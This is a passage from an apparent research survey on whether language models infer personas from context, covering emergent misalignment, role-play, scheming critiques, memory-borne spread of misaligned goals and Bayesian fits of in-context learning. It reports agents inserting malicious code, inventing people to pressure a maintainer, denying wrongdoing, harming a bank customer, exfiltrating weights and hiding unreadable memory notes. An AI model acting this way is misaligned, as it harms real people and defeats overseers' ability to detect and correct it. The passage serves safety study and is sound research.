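| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
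| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Seven of the eight changes were in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and Grok 4 hardly responded to the context instruction. The result shows that these models respond to what the writer of a prompt seems to want. It is much weaker evidence against persona inference, because an instruction to put safety first is also evidence that a careful character is about to speak. If we treat Gemini 3 Pro's rate as the probability of a bad character, the safety instruction cut the odds by a factor of about 26, or 3.3 nats of evidence, which a blunt instruction could plausibly supply.

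### The same answers in a different frame

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, but they could not reproduce the effect with examples in the prompt. Afonin and colleagues report that the earlier team tried up to 256 examples. This result is hard to explain under the persona account, which treats training episodes and context as evidence on the same scale. If insecure code is evidence of a malicious character during training, 256 examples of it in a prompt should also have some effect.

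Afonin and colleagues got the same null result from four Gemini and Qwen models given 64 examples of insecure code. They suspect that the examples were too unlike the questions. When asked for help with a hangover, Qwen3 Max replied with code for a web application, a clear case of copying. If a model is just continuing a code file, its output may not show what it has inferred about the programmer, so the null result is weaker evidence against persona inference than it seems.

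A more direct test keeps the harmful text and changes only its presentation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, either as examples to continue or as excerpts from documents to consult. About 30% of the model's answers to broad questions were misaligned after the examples, compared with less than 1% after the documents. Both accounts can explain this gap, because the documents aren't presented as a pattern to continue, and bad advice written by someone else is little evidence about the Assistant's character.

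The accounts differ over what should happen when the harmful answers appear as a log of the Assistant's own responses. If the model were working out what the Assistant is like, such a log should be strong evidence, yet only 3.9% of the answers that followed were misaligned. When the prompt also asked the model to carry on in the same way, 52.3% were. Adding that request to the documents, which were not presented as the Assistant's work, raised the rate from 0% to 68%. The request affected the rate far more than the supposed author of the text did.

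This result is the strongest support for the deflationary view, but it has limits. The log was text in the user's message, and a model need not treat a user's account of its past as true. The request covered the attitude and decision rule behind the answers as well as their style, so it was close to an instruction to generalise. Several other models showed no gap between examples and documents. The source of the text also affected Grok 4.1, which largely resisted requests to continue harmful answers when they came from a tool, whereas Gemini followed them.

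### Playing a character and realizing one

A similar dispute concerns "weird generalisation", in which harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler that don't name him lead a model to answer as Hitler on unrelated subjects. A reader tried this on Llama 3.3 70B by putting 15 questions and answers in the user's message, and the model commented on the exercise itself. In one reply it said the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. In another it discussed, in the third person, what such a person would probably think. The reader suspected that the model was following an implicit instruction to play someone.

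The researchers who ran the experiment agreed that personas induced in context are largely role-play, because models often recognise that the user wants a persona and then use the facts to work out which one. They still regard this as a form of persona selection. They also reported early experiments in which personas induced by fine-tuning were "realized" to a larger degree.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we can understand the systems we talk to as quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In an exchange quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he holds that Claude realizes the Assistant rather than merely playing it. Roughly, a system that plays a character produces the character's words without changing its own picture of the world, whereas the beliefs and aims of a character that a system realizes guide what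 the system does.

Jack Lindsey, one of the proponents of the persona selection model, doubts that a model realizes the Assistant, because it can also write John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript and it seems odd to call that realizing Kennedy. Whether post-training makes the Assistant different in kind is an empirical question, and Lindsey thinks much of the evidence suggests it doesn't. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that contact with the world distinguishes the two cases. A model that believed it was Kennedy would soon find that it couldn't sign a cheque and that it understood Python, whereas the Assistant's users, code interpreters and memory files really exist. This is a good reason to expect a Kennedy persona to be unstable in an agent that uses tools. The argument doesn't apply to the persona of an AI with a hidden goal, because that character would expect the same users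 and interpreters.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this distinction experimentally in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models take on 15 historical personas and examined false claims that each persona would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether carries light. They measured how the model represented each claim with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activations. They also presented the claim as the model's own statement, challenged the model by saying that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it stood by the claim.

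Prompts and in-context facts changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented the truth. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers did little more to change those representations. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its representation of the character's false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from false to true. When challenged, it stood by those beliefs just 14% of the time, often withdrawing a claim while still speaking in character, as an actor might.

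By contrast, a version of Llama made emergently misaligned by fine-tuning on bad medical advice stood by false claims 56% of the time and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. Its representation of falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities moved by 0.28. Open Character Training, a longer procedure for instilling a persona, produced similar behaviour (62% and 70%) but moved the representation by only 0.12. Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't make a persona realized, which qualifies the early evidence from the weird-generalisation experiments. Sturgeon and colleagues induced emergent misalignment only by fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how fully the persona is realized in Afonin and colleagues' in-context version.

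Probes are also unreliable for this purpose. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that role-play can greatly change what they measure. After a conversation about machine consciousness was replayed to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the direction that had marked factual answers marked non-factual ones on that topic. General science questions were barely affected. When the script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped with each change of speaker. Explicit science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles and had not changed its beliefs. If so, a shift in a probe is not enough to show that a persona is realized, and the model's behaviour under challenge is more important evidence.

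### Role-play as one more hypothesis

The view that a model is only following a pattern or playing a part is compatible with Bayesian inference. "The user wants a reckless adviser" is a hypothesis about how the text will continue, and a model can assign it a probability.

Suppose a model starts with a weight of 98.9% on the ordinary Assistant, 1% on an Assistant that plays a reckless adviser because the user wants one, and 0.1% on an Assistant that really is reckless, and that either of the last two is three times as likely as the ordinary Assistant to produce each bad example. After ten examples, the ordinary Assistant has a weight of 0.15%, the role-playing one 90.8% and the truly reckless one 9.1%. The ordinary Assistant now has almost no weight, but the role-playing one is still ten times as likely as the truly reckless one, as it was at the start, because both are equally likely to produce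 the examples.

Several findings that look relevant therefore can't distinguish role-play from a real change of character. Under either explanation, misaligned answers should become more common as examples accumulate and drop sharply when some examples are truthful. Reasoning that mentions harm doesn't distinguish them either, since a malicious adviser, whether played or real, would know that its advice is dangerous.

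Evidence about the request is more useful. Someone setting up a game or a test would write a string of bizarre answers followed by an ordinary question. Gemini's remark that the user was testing it fits that hypothesis, as does the jump from 3.9% to 52.3% when Liu and colleagues asked for more of the same. In training, too, a request changes what bad behaviour implies. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

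The behaviour should also end differently under the two hypotheses. If the model is playing a part, it should stop as soon as the user says that the exercise is over, however many examples came before. If the Assistant has really become reckless, that statement would give it no reason to stop, and restoring the ordinary Assistant would take a good deal of contrary evidence. An experimenter could vary the number of examples and check whether one sentence ending the exercise always restores normal behaviour. That sentence should not ask for safe answers, because such a request could change the behaviour under either hypothesis.

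### What this means for evidence of scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) apply the deflationary view to scheming research. In one study they discuss, the prompt tells a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the model does so. The researchers who ran the study treated this as a warning about models that hide their abilities. Summerfield and colleagues reply that models' tendency to follow instructions could also explain the result. In other studies, a prompt gives a model a goal to achieve at all costs, then information that conflicts with it, and the model wavers between the two. Summerfield and colleagues note that nobody would call it an existential risk if a model wavered in the same way between two desserts. They compare such models to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't reveal what the actor wants or predict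 their behavior offstage.

This is a fair criticism of experiments that give a model both the motive and the opportunity to scheme. They show that the model is capable of scheming, but not whether it has a propensity to scheme unprompted. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) repeats the objection and looks for incidents outside the laboratory instead. But the actor comparison assumes that the system has a settled way of behaving when nobody has given it a part. Summerfield and colleagues themselves doubt that models have a single identity of that kind. If the Assistant is also a part, then the model's behavior in deployment is what matters.

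The tests that expose role-play are least reliable for schemers. A sincerely reckless adviser will defend its bad advice when challenged, but a schemer has every reason to withdraw the claim, agree that it was only a game and go back to being helpful. Withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the scheming was only an act.

Role-play can also cause harm when a model has tools. If a model behaves badly only when it infers that a scene is staged, its safety depends on how well it can tell staged scenes from real ones. A model that is working in a real company's network but assigns a 90% probability to being in a test will mostly act as it would in a test.

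## The view that goals also come from trained drives, reasoning and memory

A deployed model's goal might also come from a drive that training built into its weights, from its reasoning during a hard task, or from a note saved in an earlier session. On this view, models have a persona prior, but even someone who knew it exactly would mispredict some of their behavior.

### Agency behind the Assistant

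Marks and colleagues do not assume that their persona selection model is complete. They ask whether all of a system's agency comes from the Assistant. They define agency roughly as having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. They describe a spectrum of possible answers.

At one end is the *shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, which it could stop doing in unusual circumstances. At the other end is the *operating system* view, in which the network runs a simulation containing the Assistant, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. The network no more uses the Assistant to pursue goals than the laws of physics use people to pursue goals. A relaxed version of this view allows post-training to add simple machinery,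 such as a filter for sexual content, but no new agency.

The *router* lies between these extremes. The network always simulates some persona, but a simple mechanism learned in post-training chooses which one, and the choice can serve a goal that none of the personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would answer honestly and Alice would never be asked, so an auditor who examined either persona would find no dishonesty, even though the system as a whole deceives its users.

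In two other pictures, there is a human-like psychology behind the Assistant. An *actor* is a second persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the part for its own reasons. An *author* writes a story in which the Assistant is a character, and may turn a helpful Assistant bad halfway through to serve the plot, even though the Assistant itself has no such plan. Both fit easily into the Bayesian account, because actors and authors are hidden causes that a model could infer from text. The shoggoth picture does not fit, and the router picture fits only in part.

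Agency is possible without a persona. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues still think that personas probably account for much of a chatbot's agency. They argue that reusing characters is a simple way to fit the data, and they cite a common view among developers that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. For example, language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text. Marks and colleagues compare the reuse of personas to the evolution of vertebrates, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a new limb for each.

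More reinforcement learning creates more chances to teach behaviour from scratch and makes the network less like its base model. It is less clear whether it would also end the reuse of personas. That might happen if developers trained models for work that no character in the pretraining text has ever done, such as running hundreds of scattered factories directly. But each new model's pretraining text contains more about earlier AI systems, and so offers a richer AI character to adapt. Marks and colleagues did not find their explanatory model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report this as an impression, without measurements.

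### The coin-flip experiment

One of their experiments seems to reveal preferences in text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and breaks off just before the result. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, a kind of task Claude prefers. Tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

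Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 versions, pairing five tasks Claude prefers with five it avoids and swapping the sides of the coin. Claude systematically gave more probability to the outcome it preferred. Its base model usually stayed near 50%.

A pure text predictor has no reason to predict that coins will favour the Assistant. The missing word was also part of the user's text, whereas post-training teaches a model to write the Assistant's lines. The bias is therefore good evidence that post-training changes more than those lines. It is much weaker evidence of a hidden agent, because a bias in a single word involves no planning and has other possible explanations. The network might have preferences that mirror the Assistant's, or it might predict stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues also suggest "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits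 affect everything the network writes, which would be consistent with the operating-system view. In the water supply example, an aversion to text that leads up to a harmful request would produce the same bias. Pairing two harmless tasks, one of which Claude prefers, would rule that out.

Other observations by Marks and colleagues are mixed. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued with the metadata of a notebook file, much as a base model would. This counts against a strong shoggoth, which should have aims outside chats too. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the opening of a recipe for anthrax, which was not a dialogue either.

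*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tests the link between network and character more directly. The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents to teach it that "Qwen3" holds a certain false belief, then checked whether it acted as though the belief were true, as a model that predicts its persona should. The model acted on the belief to a moderate extent if it was harmless, and much less if acting on it would harm the user. When the claim about Qwen3 appeared only in the context, the model did not act on it at all. The moderate effect suggests that persona prediction explains some of the model's behavior. The smaller effect is ambiguous, since a harmful belief may be out of character for Qwen3, or training may have made the network protect users whatever it expects Qwen3 to do.

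A trained drive could be much less coherent than a shoggoth's secret plan. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that try to look as if they have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. It speculates that much of this behaviour comes from a "kludge of motivations" that performed well in training, and does not attribute it to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. A defender of the persona account may be right to call such a drive a trait of the Assistant, but the trait would then come from what training rewarded, and studying the characters in the pretraining text would not have predicted it.

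### Goals that come from a task

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes how a model with largely benign motivations could acquire an ambitious goal while in use. Someone gives it an unusually ambitious task. In the real world it has more computing power within reach, and more people to influence, than it had in testing, so it may consider for the first time that gaining power would help it do well. A footnote adds, more speculatively, that more capable models might arrive at such goals by reflecting on what they want to achieve. Neither route requires the goal to be simple, or common among characters in the pretraining text. (Whether training and deployment tend to favour the same goals is a separate dispute.)

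Such reasoning can change which goal a persona adopts without changing the weights on the personas. Bayes' rule governs those weights, but it does not determine what a persona such as a conscientious engineer will conclude after thinking about an impossible deadline for an hour.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that much can depend on the means a model finds. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

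In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, when another user called the code malicious, Mythos 5 denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accident.

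Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it was trying to complete the exercise and kept looking for ways to do so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the intended scope, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests were misaligned, but that the models were trying to solve the exercises throughout.

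Under a persona account, a hacking exercise could still make a ruthless hacker persona more probable. But the agent's goal was in its instructions from the start, so the open question is why it chose those means. It may have inferred a ruthless character, or training may have given it a habit of persisting until something works. The incident is consistent with both explanations.

### How a goal outlasts its context

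The posterior a model forms in one context is lost when that context ends, and the next session starts from the persona prior again. Developers increasingly give agents ways to carry text from one context to the next, including persistent memory, shared files and summaries that replace a long context when it fills up.

Summarising an agent's context can preserve a goal but lose the doubts about it. In the AISI incident, the agent kept pursuing the exercise as its context was repeatedly summarised. The security company NeuralTrust, describing AISI's technical report, explains that summarising can turn a suspicion that a target might be a real person into false certainty that the target is part of the simulation. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

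Suppose an agent thinks it is 60% likely that its target is simulated, but the summary passed to its next context presents this as fact. If the agent starts that context at even odds and multiplies them by 19 after reading the summary, it becomes 95% confident with no new evidence. An ideal reader would know that summaries leave out doubts and would stay near 60%.

Memory can also raise the weight on a rare persona, unless the model corrects for what the memory leaves out. In the ideal theory, a predictor's own writing does not shift the weight on any persona on average, because many uneventful continuations each count slightly against a rare persona, while an occasional striking one counts heavily for it. But a memory file keeps mostly the striking ones. If an agent writes no note after an uneventful session, its context in later sessions includes the evidence for the rare persona without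 the evidence against it.

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 Redwood Research post by Alex Mallen, describes another reason why some goals would spread. A model with a long-term goal has a motive to make later instances share it, since they can then work towards it too. Mallen imagines a model that occasionally dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does something small about this, but once in a while it leaves a note in its memory, in a form that people cannot read, which makes later instances care more. After many rounds, the concern could grow strong enough to motivate a model to secretly sabotage the next model's training data. Mallen uses the term *memetic spread* for cases where long-term memory makes an initially rare disposition more common or stronger.

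The rarity of a bad disposition offers much less protection when a system's sessions share a memory. A disposition that appears in one session in a thousand has an 82% chance of not appearing in a test of 200 independent sessions, but a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand. If that one session leaves a note that passes the disposition on to later sessions, it is no longer rare. Mallen adds that auditors could build a memory as large as a real one but might be unable to reproduce the long history of choices about what to keep. One proposed safeguard is to monitor the model with a copy that cannot read the model's memories. The copy still starts from the original persona prior, but it may miss bad actions because it lacks context.

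In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative, with no clear examples. By 2026 Redwood Research considered spread in deployment the most plausible route to consistent, deliberate misalignment in the near future, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. A model that schemes from training onwards has to behave well through most of its training and testing, while a model that acquires a goal in deployment doesn't have to hide it during those stages. The goal could spread to other instances through shared code or the public internet, and an agent that gained control of a company's servers could alter their system prompts or add steering vectors to their activations. The post's example of a milder case is xAI's Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

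Redwood Research therefore wants developers to assess in their risk reports how stable a model's motivations are over a whole deployment, instead of assuming they stay the same. It reviewed reports from five companies, and only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread, though its overall risk assessments did not mention it again. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model could not plan and act stealthily enough over long periods. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected this to stop being true soon.

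### Testing whether goals spread

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested the mechanism with pairs of sessions. In the first session, a system prompt makes an agent misaligned, but the agent lacks the tool or the opportunity to act. In the second, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task inherits the first agent's memory and can act. A run succeeds if the first agent records the goal and the second carries it out. In one of the 20 scenarios, an agent at a bank's fraud desk can add an innocent customer to a fraud database shared between banks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in seven of eight runs after a misaligned first session and in none after a neutral one.

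The first agent's prompt came in two forms. One stated the goal outright and could also suggest saving it for later sessions. The other described only what the agent valued and believed, without telling it to act on this or write anything down. The table pools results from ten models. Its last row shows results with a separate model added to screen each note before storing it.

| Runs in which the second agent acted | All | Clearly harmful actions | Actions harmful in context |
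|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 58% | 48% | 68% |
| Values only | 18% | 14% | 22% |
| Goal stated, notes screened | 27% | 14% | 40% |

The values-only result matters most here, because the first agent had to work out the goal and think of passing it on. The experiment shows that a goal can pass from one context to another. Its rates don't show how often misalignment would spread in ordinary use, or how often a model would start the process unprompted, because an automated search had selected the prompts that best produced the behaviour. With neutral prompts, the behaviour never occurred.

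Das and colleagues tested how long the goals lasted by putting up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, for ten combinations of model and scenario. The memory grew considerably in eight of these, and in five of the eight the second agent still acted nearly as often as if it had just received the note. The three where it did not were the most harmful scenarios in the test. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a warning in the eleventh session that the earlier note was malicious, and the behaviour did not persist. A goal could also pass from one model to another. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a plan to copy model weights to an outside machine in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini had written it.

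The second agent may have adopted the goal, or it may only be obeying the note. An agent that had adopted the goal should wait for a suitable moment. The second agents attempted the action in 72% of runs when they had an opportunity, but also in 32% of runs when they did not, rising to 47% for the clearly harmful actions. This looks more like following a standing instruction, which is still a problem in practice but is not evidence that the agent's character changed.

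*Misalignment-continuation evaluations* focus on the second half of the process. A researcher gives a model a transcript in which an agent has begun to misbehave, presents it as the model's own earlier work, and records whether the model carries on, corrects the problem or ignores it. One small version cuts the transcript just after the misbehaviour becomes visible, asks for one more step, and checks whether the model admits what it has apparently done. The AI Security Institute's version uses a research agent that has started to sabotage a project, and also compares the model's reasoning with its output. Early results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the sabotage.

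These evaluations depend on the model accepting the transcript as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) investigates whether models can recognise inserted or edited replies, and warns that this could undermine such tests. A model that notices the insertion might behave better than it would in a real deployment, or it might behave worse because it takes the transcript as a request to play along.

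### Whether everything is just more evidence

Defenders of the persona account can reply that it already covers reasoning, summaries and memories, because all of them are text. The second agents in Das and colleagues' experiments had neutral prompts and unchanged weights, so the inherited memory must explain what they did. On their view, a note from an earlier session adds to the log odds between two personas as any other text would.

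This reply largely succeeds for memory, because a goal can persist without any new kind of inference if evidence for it reaches the next context. The reply works less well for reasoning. A chain of thought is text that the model conditions on, but if it leads the same persona from a task to a dangerous plan, the reasoning explains most of that change and the weighting of personas explains little. The account does not cover trained drives that belong to no persona.

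The reply also threatens to make the account unfalsifiable, because a mixture of personas can fit almost any behaviour if a theorist may add a persona with the right goal after seeing the behaviour. If a model sabotages a project, the theorist can say that a saboteur persona had some weight, and if the model then stops, that a careful researcher persona again outweighs it.

The Bayesian account makes predictions once researchers fix the personas, their prior probabilities and the likelihoods in advance. They could measure how far each of two independent notes shifts the odds in a fresh session, then predict the effect of both together, or of one note and a given amount of contrary evidence. Deleting a note and seeing the behaviour disappear would not be enough to support the account, because the same thing would happen with a model that just follows written instructions.

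In the Qwen3 result, the model ignored a statement in its context about what Qwen3 believes. A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that the model did not accept the statement. This reply can be tested, because a model that did not accept the statement should also fail to name the belief when asked what Qwen3 thinks. If it names the belief but does not act on it, then its picture of the character does not determine its behaviour.

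Persona leakage needs a similar test. If the coin-flip bias comes from the Assistant's traits, it should shrink in text unrelated to the Assistant, such as a story about two people who toss a coin to choose between the same tasks. A bias that came from the network's own preferences would be less likely to shrink.

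## Whether updating in context follows Bayes' rule

The persona account can predict when a model will switch personas only if evidence in the context accumulates roughly according to Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the account's log-odds sums are a metaphor, and knowing a persona's prior would be little help in predicting how much text it takes to bring that persona out.

A model could follow Bayes' rule in three senses. Its behaviour may match the curve that the rule predicts. The network may compute a posterior, meaning that some internal quantity tracks the weight on each hypothesis and controls the output. Or the probabilities the model states when asked may be coherent with one another. None of these guarantees the others, so they need separate tests. For example, a model's behaviour could match the predicted curve even if its stated probabilities add up to more than 100%.

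### A curve for the weight on a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derived a formula for the combined effect of examples in the prompt and activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. They compare a target persona c with its complement c′, which covers any behaviour that doesn't fit the persona. After a prompt x, the log odds of c against c′ are the log prior odds, b, plus the evidence from the examples. To estimate that evidence, they assume that each answer in the prompt that conflicts with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In their experiments every example fits the persona, so each one lowers only the log-likelihood of c′, by the same amount. The evidence from N examples would then be proportional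 to N.

Real models gain less from each further example. Earlier studies of long prompts had found that the loss on the n-th example, above its eventual floor, falls roughly as A/n^α. Bigelow and colleagues scale the evidence down to match, by adding up these terms:

$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

To build a steering vector, they subtract a model's average activations on one set of texts from its average activations on a contrasting set. If the network represents the persona along a single direction, the log odds rise in a straight line along it. Adding the vector with strength m then adds a·m to the log odds whatever the prompt contains, which is why they describe steering as a change to the prior. The full model is

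$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The persona becomes more probable than its complement when this sum passes zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent α does not come from Bayes' rule. If the examples were independent, an ideal reader would have α = 0, and Bigelow and colleagues define their discount as a ratio to what such a reader would gain. A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the examples overlap, so an ideal reader would discount them too. The fitted curve cannot distinguish this explanation from a critic's view that the network makes poor use of long prompts.

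As an illustration with made-up numbers, let γ = 1, α = 0.3 and m = 0. The first example then adds 1 nat of evidence, the tenth adds 0.36 and the hundredth adds 0.18. The table gives the probability of the persona for two illustrative priors.

| Examples | b = −6 | b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 27% | 0.09% |
| 13 | 51% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 89% | 2.1% |
| 35 | 99.8% | 51% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 97% |

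The crossover comes near 13 examples for b = −6 and near 35 for b = −12, so doubling the log prior odds multiplies the number of examples by about 2.7. The number would only double if evidence added up at a constant rate, as it does in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Making a persona rarer therefore gives somewhat more protection than the theorem implies, but still not a great deal. Here, lowering the prior odds by a factor of about 400 means the user needs 22 more examples. Steering can undo some of that protection. If a = 2, a steering strength of 1 raises the starting log odds from −6 to −4 and moves the crossover from 13 examples to about 7.

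### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Someone with the persona would answer "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by always agreeing.

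The prompts contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character. For each prompt length and each of 33 steering strengths, the researchers drew 100 random prompts and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on a new question. They fitted a, b, γ and α to the averages. The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

To check the fit, they left out some steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. Predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones, averaged over the five personas, and predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.98 and 0.91) and Gemma 2 9B (0.97 for both).

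The formula also worked outside this setting. It predicted probabilities with a correlation of 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

The formula fit the effects of steering only within limits. At high strengths the model's answers drifted towards chance, even after very long prompts, and in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, steering had no clear effect. Within those limits, the effects of steering and examples added up. This is more informative than the S-shape of the curve, because a theory that treated steering and examples as unrelated techniques would not predict additivity. But it is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than it may seem, because the log odds of "yes" against "no" are the difference between two output scores,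 and any two influences that each shift that difference would roughly add.

The high correlations are also fairly narrow evidence, because the data left out of the fit came from the same personas at other steering strengths. The formula had already been fitted to how each persona responds to examples. Nobody measured a persona's prior separately and then used it to predict the crossover. The prior b is whatever value makes the curve fit, so a persona that took unexpectedly many examples to bring out would get a lower prior.

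Because the fit uses averaged results, it can't show whether a model blends personas in proportion to their weights or uses only the most probable one. If the model switched abruptly from one character to the other at a different point in each prompt, the average over 100 prompts would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

The evidence is also limited by the size of the models and the use of only two hypotheses. Bigelow and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 70B and again found a correlation of 0.98, so the formula applies beyond very small models. The larger model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, but it dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The two hypotheses are a persona and everything else, which is a crude picture of a model that can play thousands of characters. *Stories in Space* (2026) goes somewhat further by tracking a model's beliefs as a distribution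 over six emotions while it reads a story.

### Other curves fit too

A formula can fit well without being the right explanation, so it helps to compare it with rivals. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did this with a different Bayesian formula. In its simplest form, the probability of the next example after n examples is

$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

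Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors on the right task and on the alternatives, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that those tasks give to an example. K measures how much the model learns from one example. They compared this with two power laws and a logistic curve, none of which assumes anything about inference.

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on GINC, Xie and colleagues' artificial language, in which all five concepts are equally common. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, so the Bayesian formula approximately recovered the true prior. It also extrapolated best of the four formulas. When each was fitted to the first 5% of the data and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better of the two power laws and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

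The advantage disappeared on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168. The logistic curve had the lowest by a small margin, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian inference and say they have not proved more than that.

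Evidence grows in proportion to n in Arora and colleagues' law, as a power of n in Bigelow and colleagues', and only as the logarithm of n in the logistic curve. If all of these formulas fit real models about equally well, we cannot tell from the shape of a learning curve how a model accumulates evidence.

The fitted parameters may still be useful. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning had lowered the fitted prior on harmful behaviour and on three personality traits. With enough examples, the posterior still reached its maximum. They read this as evidence that instruction tuning changes how readily a model adopts a behaviour but not what it knows about the behaviour. Their toy experiments suggest that this depends on the training method. When they trained small transformers with direct preference optimisation,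 which trains a model to favour one text over another, the probabilities within each task also changed, and all four curves fitted less well.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) provides a more pointed test of the copying view. It applies the same kind of belief curve to models that learn the structure of a graph from their context, and adds a penalty for complex structures. A model that merely repeats recent tokens should not need more evidence for a complicated graph than for a simple one, so a penalty above zero would count against copying. An S-shaped curve alone is not evidence against it.

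### Looking for the posterior inside the network

Another approach is to look for the weights themselves. Yan and colleagues describe a network's activations after t tokens, at a middle layer, as

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

Each θ_k is a direction representing one task, μ_t is an average over all tasks, and ν depends only on the latest token. The coefficients β are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the network computes a posterior, β_{t,k} should equal the probability of task k given the text so far.

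Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on dice rolls, regression problems and simple chains of symbols, where they could calculate that probability exactly, and the coefficients tracked it. They also proved that two more transformer layers are enough to turn such activations into the correct Bayesian prediction. This match is much better evidence that the models compute a posterior than a fitted curve would be, because the researchers knew the correct answer beforehand.

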